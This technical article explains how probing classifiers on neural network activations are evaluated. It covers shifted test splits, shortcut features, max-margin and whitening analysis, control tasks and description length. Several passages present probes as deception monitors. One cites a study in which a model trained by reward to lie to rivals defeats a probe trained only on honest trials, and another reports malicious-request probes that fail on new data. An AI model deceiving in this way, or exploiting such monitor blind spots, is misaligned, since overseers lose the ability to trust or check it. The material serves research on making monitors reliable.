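# Testing Probing Classifiers with Shifted Training and Test Data

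## What a probe is and what its score can mean

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to predict a property of the network's input or output, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a reply is deceptive. This activity consists of long lists of numbers with no labels to show what each one represents, and a probe can test with little computation whether the numbers predict the property. Early work used probes mainly to study what language models learn about grammar. More recently, researchers have proposed them as monitors for deception and other unwanted behaviour.

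A high probe score is hard to interpret because the probe may be detecting the property itself or another feature that correlates with it in the data. Ordinary test data seldom distinguish these cases. Some researchers therefore deliberately build test data that differ from the training data in a way that should make a probe fail if it relies on the correlated feature.

### From activations to a trained probe

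A neural network is made of layers. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors that the layer below produced. These new vectors are called activations. In Llama-2-7B, a mid-sized language model from 2023, the activation for one token at one layer has 4,096 numbers.

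The usual notation comes from Belinkov (2021), *Probing Classifiers*, a short critical review of the method. The model is *f*, the input is *x*, and the activations at layer *l* are *f_l(x)*. The probe is a second function, *g*, which maps *f_l(x)* to a property *z*. To train it, a researcher runs sentences already annotated with *z* through *f* and saves the activations at layer *l* with their annotations. Training uses only these pairs, not the text, and adjusts the probe's parameters to predict the annotations as well as possible. The model's weights stay frozen throughout.

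The simplest probe is linear. It computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the activation vector, *W* holds one row of weights for each possible label, *b* is a list of offsets, and the softmax function turns the resulting numbers into probabilities. Other probes are small networks, such as the one in *Test Harder than You Train* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2021), which has a single hidden layer of 64 units. As Belinkov points out, a probe's score depends on the probe and the annotated dataset as well as on the model and its training data. A statement such as "the model scores 97 percent on parts of speech" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out the probe and both datasets.

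Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces the inspiration for probing to neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers to decode what a person is seeing or doing from patterns of brain activity. Belinkov dates the first studies of neural networks in this style to 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word). In 2016 the method spread to translation systems and to vectors that summarise whole sentences, and Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied it to image recognition. They called their classifiers "probes" and likened them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without disturbing anything.

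### Random splits and AUROC

A probe's score on its own training examples means little, since a flexible enough classifier can memorise them. Researchers therefore hold some examples back. The standard method is a random split, in which they shuffle all the annotated examples, train on perhaps 70 percent and test on the rest.

Testing on a random split of the data catches a probe that has memorised individual examples, but little else. Both halves come from the same pool, with the same topics, writers and annotation habits, so any regularity that helps the probe in training helps it about equally in testing, even if it is unrelated to the property being probed. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) makes a related criticism of language processing in general. It recommends several independent test sets or, where these can't be collected, several deliberately biased splits, on the grounds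 that both give more realistic estimates of performance than repeated random splits.

For a property with many possible values, such as part of speech, the score is normally accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. For yes-or-no properties, much recent work reports AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a paper on probes for faulty tool calls by language models, defines AUROC as the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

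Four examples are enough to work it out. Suppose a deception probe gives two deceptive replies the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies the scores 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a deceptive reply with an honest one:

| Deceptive reply | Honest reply | Right order? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe would label two of the four replies correctly, an accuracy of 50 percent. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, only on the ranking. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the ranking runs backwards. For example, flipping the sign of every score above would give an AUROC of 0.25. An AUROC near zero therefore doesn't mean that information is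 absent, because the probe separates the two classes almost perfectly but with the labels reversed.

### Three claims that one score may seem to support

Suppose a probe scores well on held-out examples. Readers, and sometimes researchers, take this to support any of three claims:

1. The property is decodable, meaning that some probe can predict it from the activations better than chance.
2. The probe reads the property itself, and not a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in this dataset without being the property.
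3. The model uses the property, so that changing this information inside the model would change its output.

A probe's score directly supports the claim that a property is decodable from a network, but this doesn't mean the network learned that property. Alain and Bengio tested probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, with its weights still random. Passing the images through the random layers cut the probes' error from 8 percent to 2 percent, so the digit was highly decodable even though the network had learned nothing.

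Their paper also explains that a probe's score measures how well a linear classifier can use the information in a layer. No layer can contain more information about the right answer than the input did, because everything in the layer was computed from the input. Yet in ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block of layers tested, because the later layers rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier could use. A low score can therefore mean either that the property is missing from the layer or that it is present in a form too complex for that probe.

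Part-of-speech tagging illustrates the difference between decoding a property and reading it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The probe tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly in held-out text. That looks like good evidence that the activations carry grammatical information and that the probe has found it.

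A probe can score well without learning any grammar. Suppose it identifies the word from the activation and outputs that word's most common tag. "Flour" is nearly always a noun, so the probe would label it a noun even in "flour the board", where it is a verb. The textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2011) reports that a tagger that gives each word its most common tag is right about 90 percent of the time, whereas picking one of 45 tags at random would be right about 2 percent of the time. Testing the probe on a random set of held-out sentences would not expose the problem, because the same words appear there with the same usual tags. Part of speech is decodable here by any reasonable standard, but the probe uses only the word's identity.

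If the 90 percent figure roughly carries over to Hewitt and Liang's data, such a table cannot account for all of the real probe's 97.2 percent. The table would get about ten words in every hundred wrong, and the probe got at least seven of those ten right. But the probe could also have used word identity. When Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag as a control, the same kind of probe still learned to reproduce 71.2 percent of these meaningless labels. The seven extra words need not reflect grammar either. The probe may have relied on the neighboring word, which is often a strong clue, a possibility Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) raised in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research, mention another candidate, word frequency, which also correlates with part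 of speech. A single overall score cannot show how much each of these contributed.

*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) probed sentence vectors made by averaging the vectors of the words in the sentence. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so these vectors cannot record word order. Even so, a classifier given the sentence vector and the vectors of two of its words could tell which of the two came first 70 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent. It could do this because some words tend to precede others in English. Leaving out the sentence vector lowered accuracy by only about three points, and accuracy fell to chance when the experiment was repeated on sentences with their words shuffled.

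A part-of-speech probe might recognise the verb in "flour the board" and tag words it was not trained on from their role in the sentence. That would leave little doubt that it reads part of speech, but it would not show that the model uses part of speech for anything. Researchers train the probe after the model, which only supplies the vectors. Some later layer may use the grammatical information, or it may be a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov cites work by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that a high probe score did not necessarily go with a large loss in the model's performance.

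The probe with the better score may not find the direction that the model uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted two linear probes to predict people's year of birth from the activations of Llama-2-7B, one with a penalty on large weights and one without. The probe without the penalty had the smaller prediction error on the examples used to fit it, but altering the activations along its direction barely changed the model's output. Altering them along the other probe's direction moved the output substantially towards the intended decade. So the model used information about birth year, but not along the direction that decoded it best. The claim that a probe can read information from the activations and the claim that the model uses that information can each be true without the other.

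### Shifted splits

In a shifted split, the researcher chooses how the training and test sets differ instead of dividing the data at random. The split is useful when a suspected shortcut predicts the property in the training set but not in the test set, so that a probe relying on the shortcut will give wrong answers there. There are three main kinds of shifted split.

The test examples can be harder than the training examples. In one of Kunz and Kuhlmann's 2021 experiments, the training set contained only words that carried their usual tag, and the test set only words that did not. The imaginary probe that looks up each word's usual tag in a table would get every familiar word in that test wrong, so the split helps test whether a tagging probe relies on grammar or word identity. The test examples have to be harder for the suspected shortcut, though. The same paper also splits examples by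 sentence length, which would not expose this probe because a table of usual tags works just as well in a long sentence as in a short one.

The test data can instead separate two labels that agreed throughout training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a language model should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same on ally trials, so a probe trained only on those trials might have learned either. On rival trials they are opposites. At the final layer of a model that had learned from rewards to deceive rivals every time, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 as a detector of the true bit on rival trials. This almost perfectly reversed ranking is what one would expect from a probe that follows the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds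 of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. It had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the improvement, but it shows that the true bit was decodable. The ally-trained probe's failure is therefore evidence that it had not learned to track the true bit, but not that the activations lacked that information.

Finally, the test examples can come from new topics or datasets. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) trains on four of its five datasets and tests on the fifth. Such a test shows how widely a probe works, which is what matters most to anyone who wants to use it as a monitor. It gives weaker evidence about whether the probe relies on shortcuts. Topic, wording and style may all change together, so a drop in the score does not identify which feature caused the probe to fail, and the test would not detect a shortcut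 common to all five datasets.

None of these designs tests whether the model uses the property. A probe's score depends only on the labels and the activations at layer *l*, so once the labels are fixed, deleting every layer above *l* would not change the score on any split, random or shifted. Whether the model uses the property depends on what those upper layers do with the information, and finding that out requires an intervention, which means changing the activations while the model runs.

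## Why a probe can succeed by reading a correlated feature

Shifted splits are needed because training only searches for weights that reproduce the labels, which may not lead a probe to the property the labels name. A correlated feature can get most of the weight even when the activations also encode the property itself in a form that would give perfect accuracy. Whether this happens depends largely on the scale of each feature and the number of irrelevant dimensions in the activations.

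### What counts as a shortcut

In a given dataset, a feature is a shortcut for a property if it predicts the property better than chance but could change while the property stayed the same. For example, pasture predicts horses because most photographs of horses show them on grass, but a horse can also be photographed on a beach. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025), a study of probes on image classifiers, uses nearly the same definition for a spurious feature, which is one that predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it.

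Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the property being probed and on the dataset. Word identity is a shortcut for a part-of-speech probe, but it is what a word-identity probe should read. If pasture appeared equally often with and without horses in a dataset, it would not predict horses and so would not be a shortcut.

Sometimes the activations encode the property only weakly, and the probe gains accuracy by also using a correlated feature. Any training method that rewards accuracy will then put weight on that feature. It is harder to explain why a probe still relies on the correlated feature when the property alone would give 100 percent accuracy.

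### A probe with two features

In a simple example, the label *y* is +1 or −1, and the activations consist of two numbers. The first is the core feature, which carries the property itself and equals *y*. The second is a shortcut, which equals 5*y* on every training example. A linear probe computes the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if negative. The probe can classify every training example correctly using the core feature alone, the shortcut alone, or any mixture of the two with positive weights.

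Logistic regression, the usual way to train such a probe, adjusts the weights in small steps. Each step adds a multiple of *y* times *x*, averaged over the examples. Here *y* times *x* is (1, 5) for every example, so a probe that starts from zero always has five times as much weight on the shortcut as on the core feature.

A 2018 theorem by Daniel Soudry and colleagues covers more complicated data. If some linear probe can classify all the training examples correctly, the weights found by gradient descent come to point in the same direction as those of the max-margin classifier. An example's margin is its label times its score, and is positive when the prediction is right. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every example a margin of at least 1.

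In the example, that condition is *w*₁ + 5*w*₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet it are (1, 5)/26. Their squares sum to 1/26, compared with 1/25 if the probe uses only the shortcut and 1 if it uses only the core feature. On a positive example, the core feature contributes 1/26 to the score and the shortcut contributes 5 × 5/26, or 25/26. The shortcut contributes 25 times as much because it is five times as large and gets five times the weight.

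The probe's results then depend entirely on what happens to the shortcut in the test set:

| Test set | Shortcut value | Margin | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 5*y* | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Shortcut made random | 5*y* or −5*y*, equally often | 1 or −24/26 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Shortcut reversed | −5*y* | −24/26 | 0% | 0 |

In the middle row, the AUROC is 0.75 even though accuracy is 50 percent, because the small weight on the core feature gives a positive example a slightly higher score than a negative one whenever their shortcut values are equal. Without that weight, the AUROC would be 0.5. A probe can therefore have an AUROC well above chance while taking only a twenty-sixth of its score from the property.

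Now suppose that one training example breaks the pattern, with a core feature of *y* and a shortcut of −5*y*. The weights must satisfy *w*₁ − 5*w*₂ ≥ 1 as well as *w*₁ + 5*w*₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives *w*₁ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are (1, 0). One counterexample in a million examples is enough to remove the shortcut completely. (This holds for the max-margin classifier. A strong penalty on large weights, or stopping the training early, can leave a lone counterexample misclassified.)

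### Why a few counterexamples are not enough in practice

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, most of which have little to do with any one property. Suppose the two features come with 4,096 others that are pure noise, each with a variance of 1. In so many dimensions, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The probe can therefore in effect memorise an example by adding a small multiple of that example's noise vector to its weights, which changes the example's score and hardly any other.

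A probe can memorise the counterexample with only a small change to its weights. If it relies on the shortcut alone, with a weight of 1/5, the counterexample has a margin of −1, which must rise to 1. The squared length of a noise vector is about 4,096, so adding 2/4,096 of the counterexample's noise vector to the weights, with the right sign, raises the margin by 2. This adds only 4/4,096, or about 0.001, to the sum of squared weights, bringing it to 0.041. Using the core feature alone gives a sum of 1, so (1, 0) is no longer the smallest solution.

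We can calculate the smallest solution exactly if we treat the noise vectors as perpendicular. With 1,000 training examples, one of them a counterexample, the shortcut contributes 0.83 to the margin of an ordinary example, the core feature contributes 0.03, and noise supplies the rest. With 100 counterexamples, the shortcut still contributes 0.62 and the core feature 0.10. This probe classifies all of its training data correctly, including the counterexamples, but it would get nearly every new counterexample wrong because it relies on noise specific to the training counterexamples to classify them.

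Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a simulation of this kind in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their data had a core feature with values of ±1, a shortcut feature with values of ±10, and 298 noise features. The shortcut agreed with the label on about 90 percent of the 1,000 training examples and about 10 percent of the test examples. A linear model reached 100 percent accuracy on the training data but less than 40 percent on the test data, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model was right on about 90 percent of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 percent of those where it didn't.

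That model had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so memorisation doesn't require more dimensions than examples. It depends on the number of dimensions relative to the number of counterexamples. If the probe adds up the counterexamples' noise vectors, each counterexample's margin grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the disturbance to any other example grows only with the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues use this to prove that the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin score than the core feature does when counterexamples make up less than a tenth of the data and both the shortcut's scale and the number of dimensions are large enough.

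An earlier paper, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), reached a similar conclusion by comparing how many examples each solution has to memorise. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the counterexamples. If the core feature is itself noisy, a model that uses it has to memorise a fixed fraction of the training set, which can easily be more examples.

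Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a more general but weaker result. They assume that the property's own features classify every training example correctly and occupy separate coordinates from the other features. They consider the examples closest to the decision boundary of a probe that uses only the property's features. If the other features also separate the two classes among those examples, max-margin training always gives the other features some weight. A small weight on them increases the margins of the closest examples, and the remaining examples have large enough margins to tolerate any decrease. The proof shows only that this weight isn't zero, so it could be too small to matter.

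### High-variance directions and whitening

The shortcut in the two-feature example gained its influence from its scale. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show how this works for activations in general. They first find the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix) and the variance *λ_k* along each one. They then rescale every direction to a variance of 1, a step known as whitening. If *v_k* is the probe's weight on direction *k* in these new units, the sum of squared weights in the original units is

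Σ *v_k*² / *λ_k*.

Max-margin training makes this sum as small as possible while keeping every margin at 1 or more. A direction with variance 25 adds only a twenty-fifth as much to the sum as a direction with variance 1 used to the same effect. Training therefore favours high-variance directions, whether or not they carry the property. The usual penalty on large weights also favours them, because it includes the same sum in the quantity that training minimises.

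The obvious remedy is to whiten the activations before training the probe, which gives all directions the same variance, so a feature's scale no longer makes it easier for the probe to use. This doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. Holstege and colleagues tried it on simulated data with a core feature of about ±1 and a shortcut five times as large. The two features agreed on 90 percent of the 1,000 training examples but only 50 percent of the test examples, so a probe that read only the shortcut would do no better than chance on the test. The ordinary probe failed the test as the number of noise dimensions grew. The probe trained on whitened activations was almost perfect when there were fewer noise dimensions than training examples, and still did much better than the ordinary probe when there were more.

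They also derive a formula for the weights that whitening produces in very large samples when noise dimensions outnumber examples. With the simulation's settings, the formula gives a contribution of about 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the shortcut.

The gains from whitening were uneven on real data. Holstege and colleagues tested three standard benchmarks and reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where the probe does worst. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the shortcut is the background. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a land bird over water or a water bird over land. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which rescales each coordinate separately and leaves the correlations between them in place.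 It also helped significantly on CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. The difference was not statistically significant on MultiNLI, where the label is whether one sentence follows from another and the shortcut is negation words. The networks had all been fine-tuned on the same task as the probe, so the results may not carry over exactly to probes on a general-purpose model.

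The MultiNLI result points to a limit of the method. Whitening helps when the shortcut lies along a high-variance direction and the property does not. If the property has the high variance instead, whitening removes that advantage. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that a model may need them for the task anyway.

Whitening can also fail when there are too few examples. When the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, some directions have almost no variance in the training set, and whitening inflates them enormously. Holstege and colleagues found that plain whitening did badly in this range, and they used a corrected estimate of the variances for their main results. With more dimensions than examples, plain whitening can have no effect. It leads to the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of exactly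 1, and the probe with 4,096 noise dimensions and 1,000 examples already had those weights. Whitening would therefore leave it just as reliant on the shortcut.

Whitening also cannot help when the core feature and the shortcut agree on every training example. In the original two-feature data, all the examples lie on the line through the origin and (1, 5). The variance is 26 along that line and zero across it. Whitening divides each example's position along the line by the square root of 26, which leaves the number *y*. The best weight on *y* is 1, which is again (1, 5)/26 in the original units.

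If each feature also has a little noise of its own, whitening does somewhat better. As agreement in training approaches 100 percent, the large-sample formula attributes almost exactly half of the score to the core feature and half to the shortcut. When the shortcut is reversed, the two halves cancel and the probe performs at chance. Whitening has removed the shortcut's advantage in scale, but the data provide no reason to prefer the core feature. The data also provide no reason to prefer one of two aliased labels, which agree on every training example, like the true bit and the prescribed answer on Jayabahu's ally trials.

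### Shortcuts in real probes

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration in trained networks. They trained linear probes on ResNet-50 to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each probe. A probe's weights form a concept activation vector, which researchers use as the direction that represents the concept inside the network. The activations had far more dimensions than there were training images, and all 148 probes classified their training images perfectly, so the max-margin argument applies.

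For each object, they then built a second, deliberately misaligned probe. They ran the first probe on more images without the object and collected 50 that it misclassified as containing the object. They trained the second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without the object. The second horse probe, for example, was trained without any images of horses. On a balanced test of whether the real object was present, the misaligned probes averaged 74 percent accuracy and the normal ones 81 percent. The two vectors for the same object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical directions). For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

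A probe trained without a single example of its concept can come within seven points of a normal probe's accuracy, but this doesn't show that the normal probe gets all of its 74 points from shortcuts. A false positive for "horse" may well be a cow, which has legs and a coat like a horse's as well as a similar background, such as a field. The similarity of 0.62 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the false positives were by definition images that scored highly along the first probe's vector, and a probe trained to pick them out would tend to point the same way.

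Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which they kept the object in each test image and replaced everything around it with a random picture that did not contain the object. The average accuracy of the normal probes fell from 82.9 to 55.1 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Part of the drop may have come from the network processing the unnatural-looking images badly. Probes trained on outlines of the object to identify which parts of the image it occupied fell only from 63.3 to 59.0 percent. So the altered images still carried some usable information about the objects, which the normal probes mostly missed, though no method in the comparison scored above 61 percent on them.

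The shortcut was easier to identify in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how vision-language models process diagrams. The probes were meant to predict the colour of a particular node, A, from the activations for one image patch. On some patches they scored 100 percent because the patch contained a coloured node and the probe read its colour without identifying it as A. The researchers then added diagrams without a node A to the training data and labelled them "not applicable", so that reading the local colour no longer gave the right label.

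Probes on language models show similar signs, though the shortcut is usually harder to identify. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests. Their accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out data from the same source and 15 to 99 percentage points lower on data from other sources. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns, which is plausible given drops of this size.

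The suspicion predates these studies. In a 2020 paper, Kunz and Kuhlmann measured how much a word's activation reveals about the words around it. They trained small probes to identify a neighbouring word, from a vocabulary of 8,282, using the activation of a single word in BERT, an early language model. At the best layer for each position, the probes identified the next word correctly 62.3 percent of the time and the previous word 51.2 percent of the time. For words two and three positions away, accuracy was 24.2 and 14.7 percent. At the bottom layer, before the model has mixed information between words, accuracy was between about 6 and 12 percent for all of these positions.

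Kunz and Kuhlmann formed the context-only hypothesis, that a grammar probe may use only the identities of the neighbouring words. Many researchers had argued that a probe which sees one word's activation at a time cannot work out grammar from the rest of the sentence, so the model must already have done so. But if the activation contains information about the neighbouring words, the probe may be working out the grammar itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann also argue that the usual baselines cannot rule this out. If a probe does better on BERT's middle layers than on plain word vectors, the middle layers may represent grammar, or they may just identify the neighbouring words, which plain word vectors do not. A network with random weights also mixes in some context, but perhaps in a less usable form than BERT does, so BERT could beat that baseline without representing grammar. The published scores were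 therefore compatible with the hypothesis, but these arguments do not prove that grammar probes rely on neighbouring words.

One of their side results fits the point about scale. They trained probes to identify the grammatical relation between two words from ELMo's bottom-layer word vectors, then repeated the test with each vector joined to a copy of itself. The copy adds no information, but with training sets of up to about 2,000 examples, the doubled vectors did better than ELMo's first contextual layer, which had beaten the single vectors at every size. With the full training set, the copy made almost no difference (72.9 percent against 72.7). The max-margin formula doesn't strictly apply to these probes, which were small networks, but the way the information was represented still affected their accuracy when examples were scarce.

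Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for a simpler shortcut in the test data. Edge probing is a family of benchmarks in which a probe labels a word or phrase, or the relation between two of them, from their activations. In 17 such datasets, they counted the test items that also appeared in the training set with only one label, since a probe could get these right by memorizing them. The share ranged from 3 percent in a dataset of relations between nouns to 98 percent in one for parts of speech. The 98 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly 90 percent accuracy of giving every word its most common tag. Memorizing only the unambiguous words should do no better than that, so Ray Choudhury and Kalra may have used a looser criterion than the one they describe.

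They then removed these items from the test sets and compared probes on BERT with probes on a copy of BERT with random weights. On the part-of-speech dataset with the 98 percent figure, the accuracy of a linear probe fell from about 96.5 to 81.6 percent on BERT and from about 62 to 17.4 percent on the random copy. The probe on the random copy had evidently relied on memorised words much more than the probe on BERT had. Accuracy also fell more on the random copy in 10 of the other 16 datasets. There were exceptions. On one filtered dataset, where the task was to say whether two words are linked in a sentence's parse tree, a linear probe on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scored 63.9 percent and a probe on its random copy scored 64.2 percent.

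Filtering the test set this way already creates a kind of shifted split. The 81.6 percent is good evidence against a probe that only looks words up in a table, but not against the context-only hypothesis. The filter did not control for neighbouring words, and those are far easier to recover from a trained BERT than from its bottom layer.

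## What control tasks and description length can and cannot rule out

Control tasks (2019) and description length (2020) are still the usual response to doubts about a probe's score. Both use a random split between training and test data. They detect probes that memorise labels or need a lot of data, but a probe that relies on a simple shortcut in the activations can pass both.

### Control tasks

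Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the words and activations of a tagging dataset and replaces the tags. Each word gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "flour" might be an adjective in every sentence. The random tags follow the same overall frequencies as the real ones. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict them, so a probe has to identify the word from its activation and remember the word's tag, which it can do only for words in the training set.

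Researchers train the same kind of probe on both sets of labels and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang compared several probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
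| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probes were 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and more than 20 points more accurate on random tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

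Low selectivity suggests that a probe has enough capacity to memorise a separate label for each word, so its score may depend little on how the activations represent the property. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses this check, unchanged, for part-of-speech tagging. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), small neural-network probes on six language models seemed to decode an object's colour, ranking the right answer in their top ten guesses at least 82 percent of the time. The control probes did as well or better on all six models, so the paper rejected the apparent successes. The label set had only about eight colours, so a probe could probably score well on this measure without decoding anything about the object.

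However, low selectivity does not prove that the real probe memorised anything. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies throughout the training of two models. Word identity was easier to decode from the activations than either property. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, which suggests that the properties were becoming easier to decode.

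An older check uses the real labels but gives the network random weights. If the probe does nearly as well as it did on the trained network, the trained layers contribute little to its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe tagged 96.3 percent of words correctly from its activations, compared with 96.6 percent from ELMo's second layer. This small difference suggests that the second layer learned almost nothing about part of speech, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer, because word identity was harder to recover from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the second layer relied less on word identity and more on something the model had learned.

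### The dispute over probe complexity

Selectivity favours simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits that an activation *R* reveals about a tag *T*:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag before the activation is known, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, measured in bits, cannot be lower than H(*T* | *R*), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of it, however complex the probe is. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode grammar or the probe has learned the task, because the probe can learn the task only from information in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues also ask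 why a measure should penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

Hewitt and Liang's own results give this objection some support. In the task of finding each word's parent in the parse tree, a probe with one hidden layer was 92.3 percent accurate and a simpler probe was 89.0 percent accurate. The more accurate probe had a selectivity of −0.7, so choosing by selectivity would have meant discarding it.

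But on the mutual-information view, a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT. It could reconstruct the whole sentence from BERT's activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should measure how easily a probe can extract the information, but they do not propose a way to do it.

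"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" replaces control tasks with control functions, which remove information from the activation instead of changing the labels. One replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was initially 3.61 bits. It fell to about 0.39 bits with the fixed vector and 0.23 with BERT, an estimated gain of 0.16 bits from context. In six of the eleven languages tested, the estimated gain was zero or negative. The true gain cannot be negative, so these estimates partly reflect imperfectly trained probes.

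Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They write a probe's loss as H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) plus a term for how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A low loss can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that fits them well. They derive nearly identical errors for selectivity and gain, and report that the two criteria agree closely in practice. Belinkov repeats in a review that the two are almost equivalent.

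The evidence that selectivity and gain rank probes similarly is weak. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between them was 0.16 for English, 0.14 for Spanish and 0.09 for French, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz point out that switching between accuracy and loss within a single criterion gives correlations just as low (0.06 to 0.18), but that may only mean that all of these rankings are unstable. Their derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, but a probe can learn Hewitt and Liang's random tags because the activations reveal the word.

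Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* that there is still no consensus on how complex a probe should be, and they report results for both linear and multilayer probes. Neither type protects against shortcuts, because even a linear probe can use simple ones, and a larger probe can use more complicated ones too.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) had just proposed a way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice has a set of activations with their labels, and Bob has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover every label. With *K* possible labels and no probe, she needs log₂ *K* bits per label. With a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, she needs −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.07 bits if *p* is 0.95, 1 bit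 if it is 0.5 and 4.3 bits if it is 0.05.

Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, however, and sending its weights would also cost bits. Online coding avoids this by having both of them train the probe as they go:

1. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels at log₂ *K* bits each.
2. Alice and Bob separately train identical probes on the examples whose labels they now share, using the same random seed.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block of labels.
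4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat the process until Alice has sent all the labels.

The total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples. Voita and Titov end their blocks at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 percent of the dataset, and so on, roughly doubling each time until they reach 100 percent.

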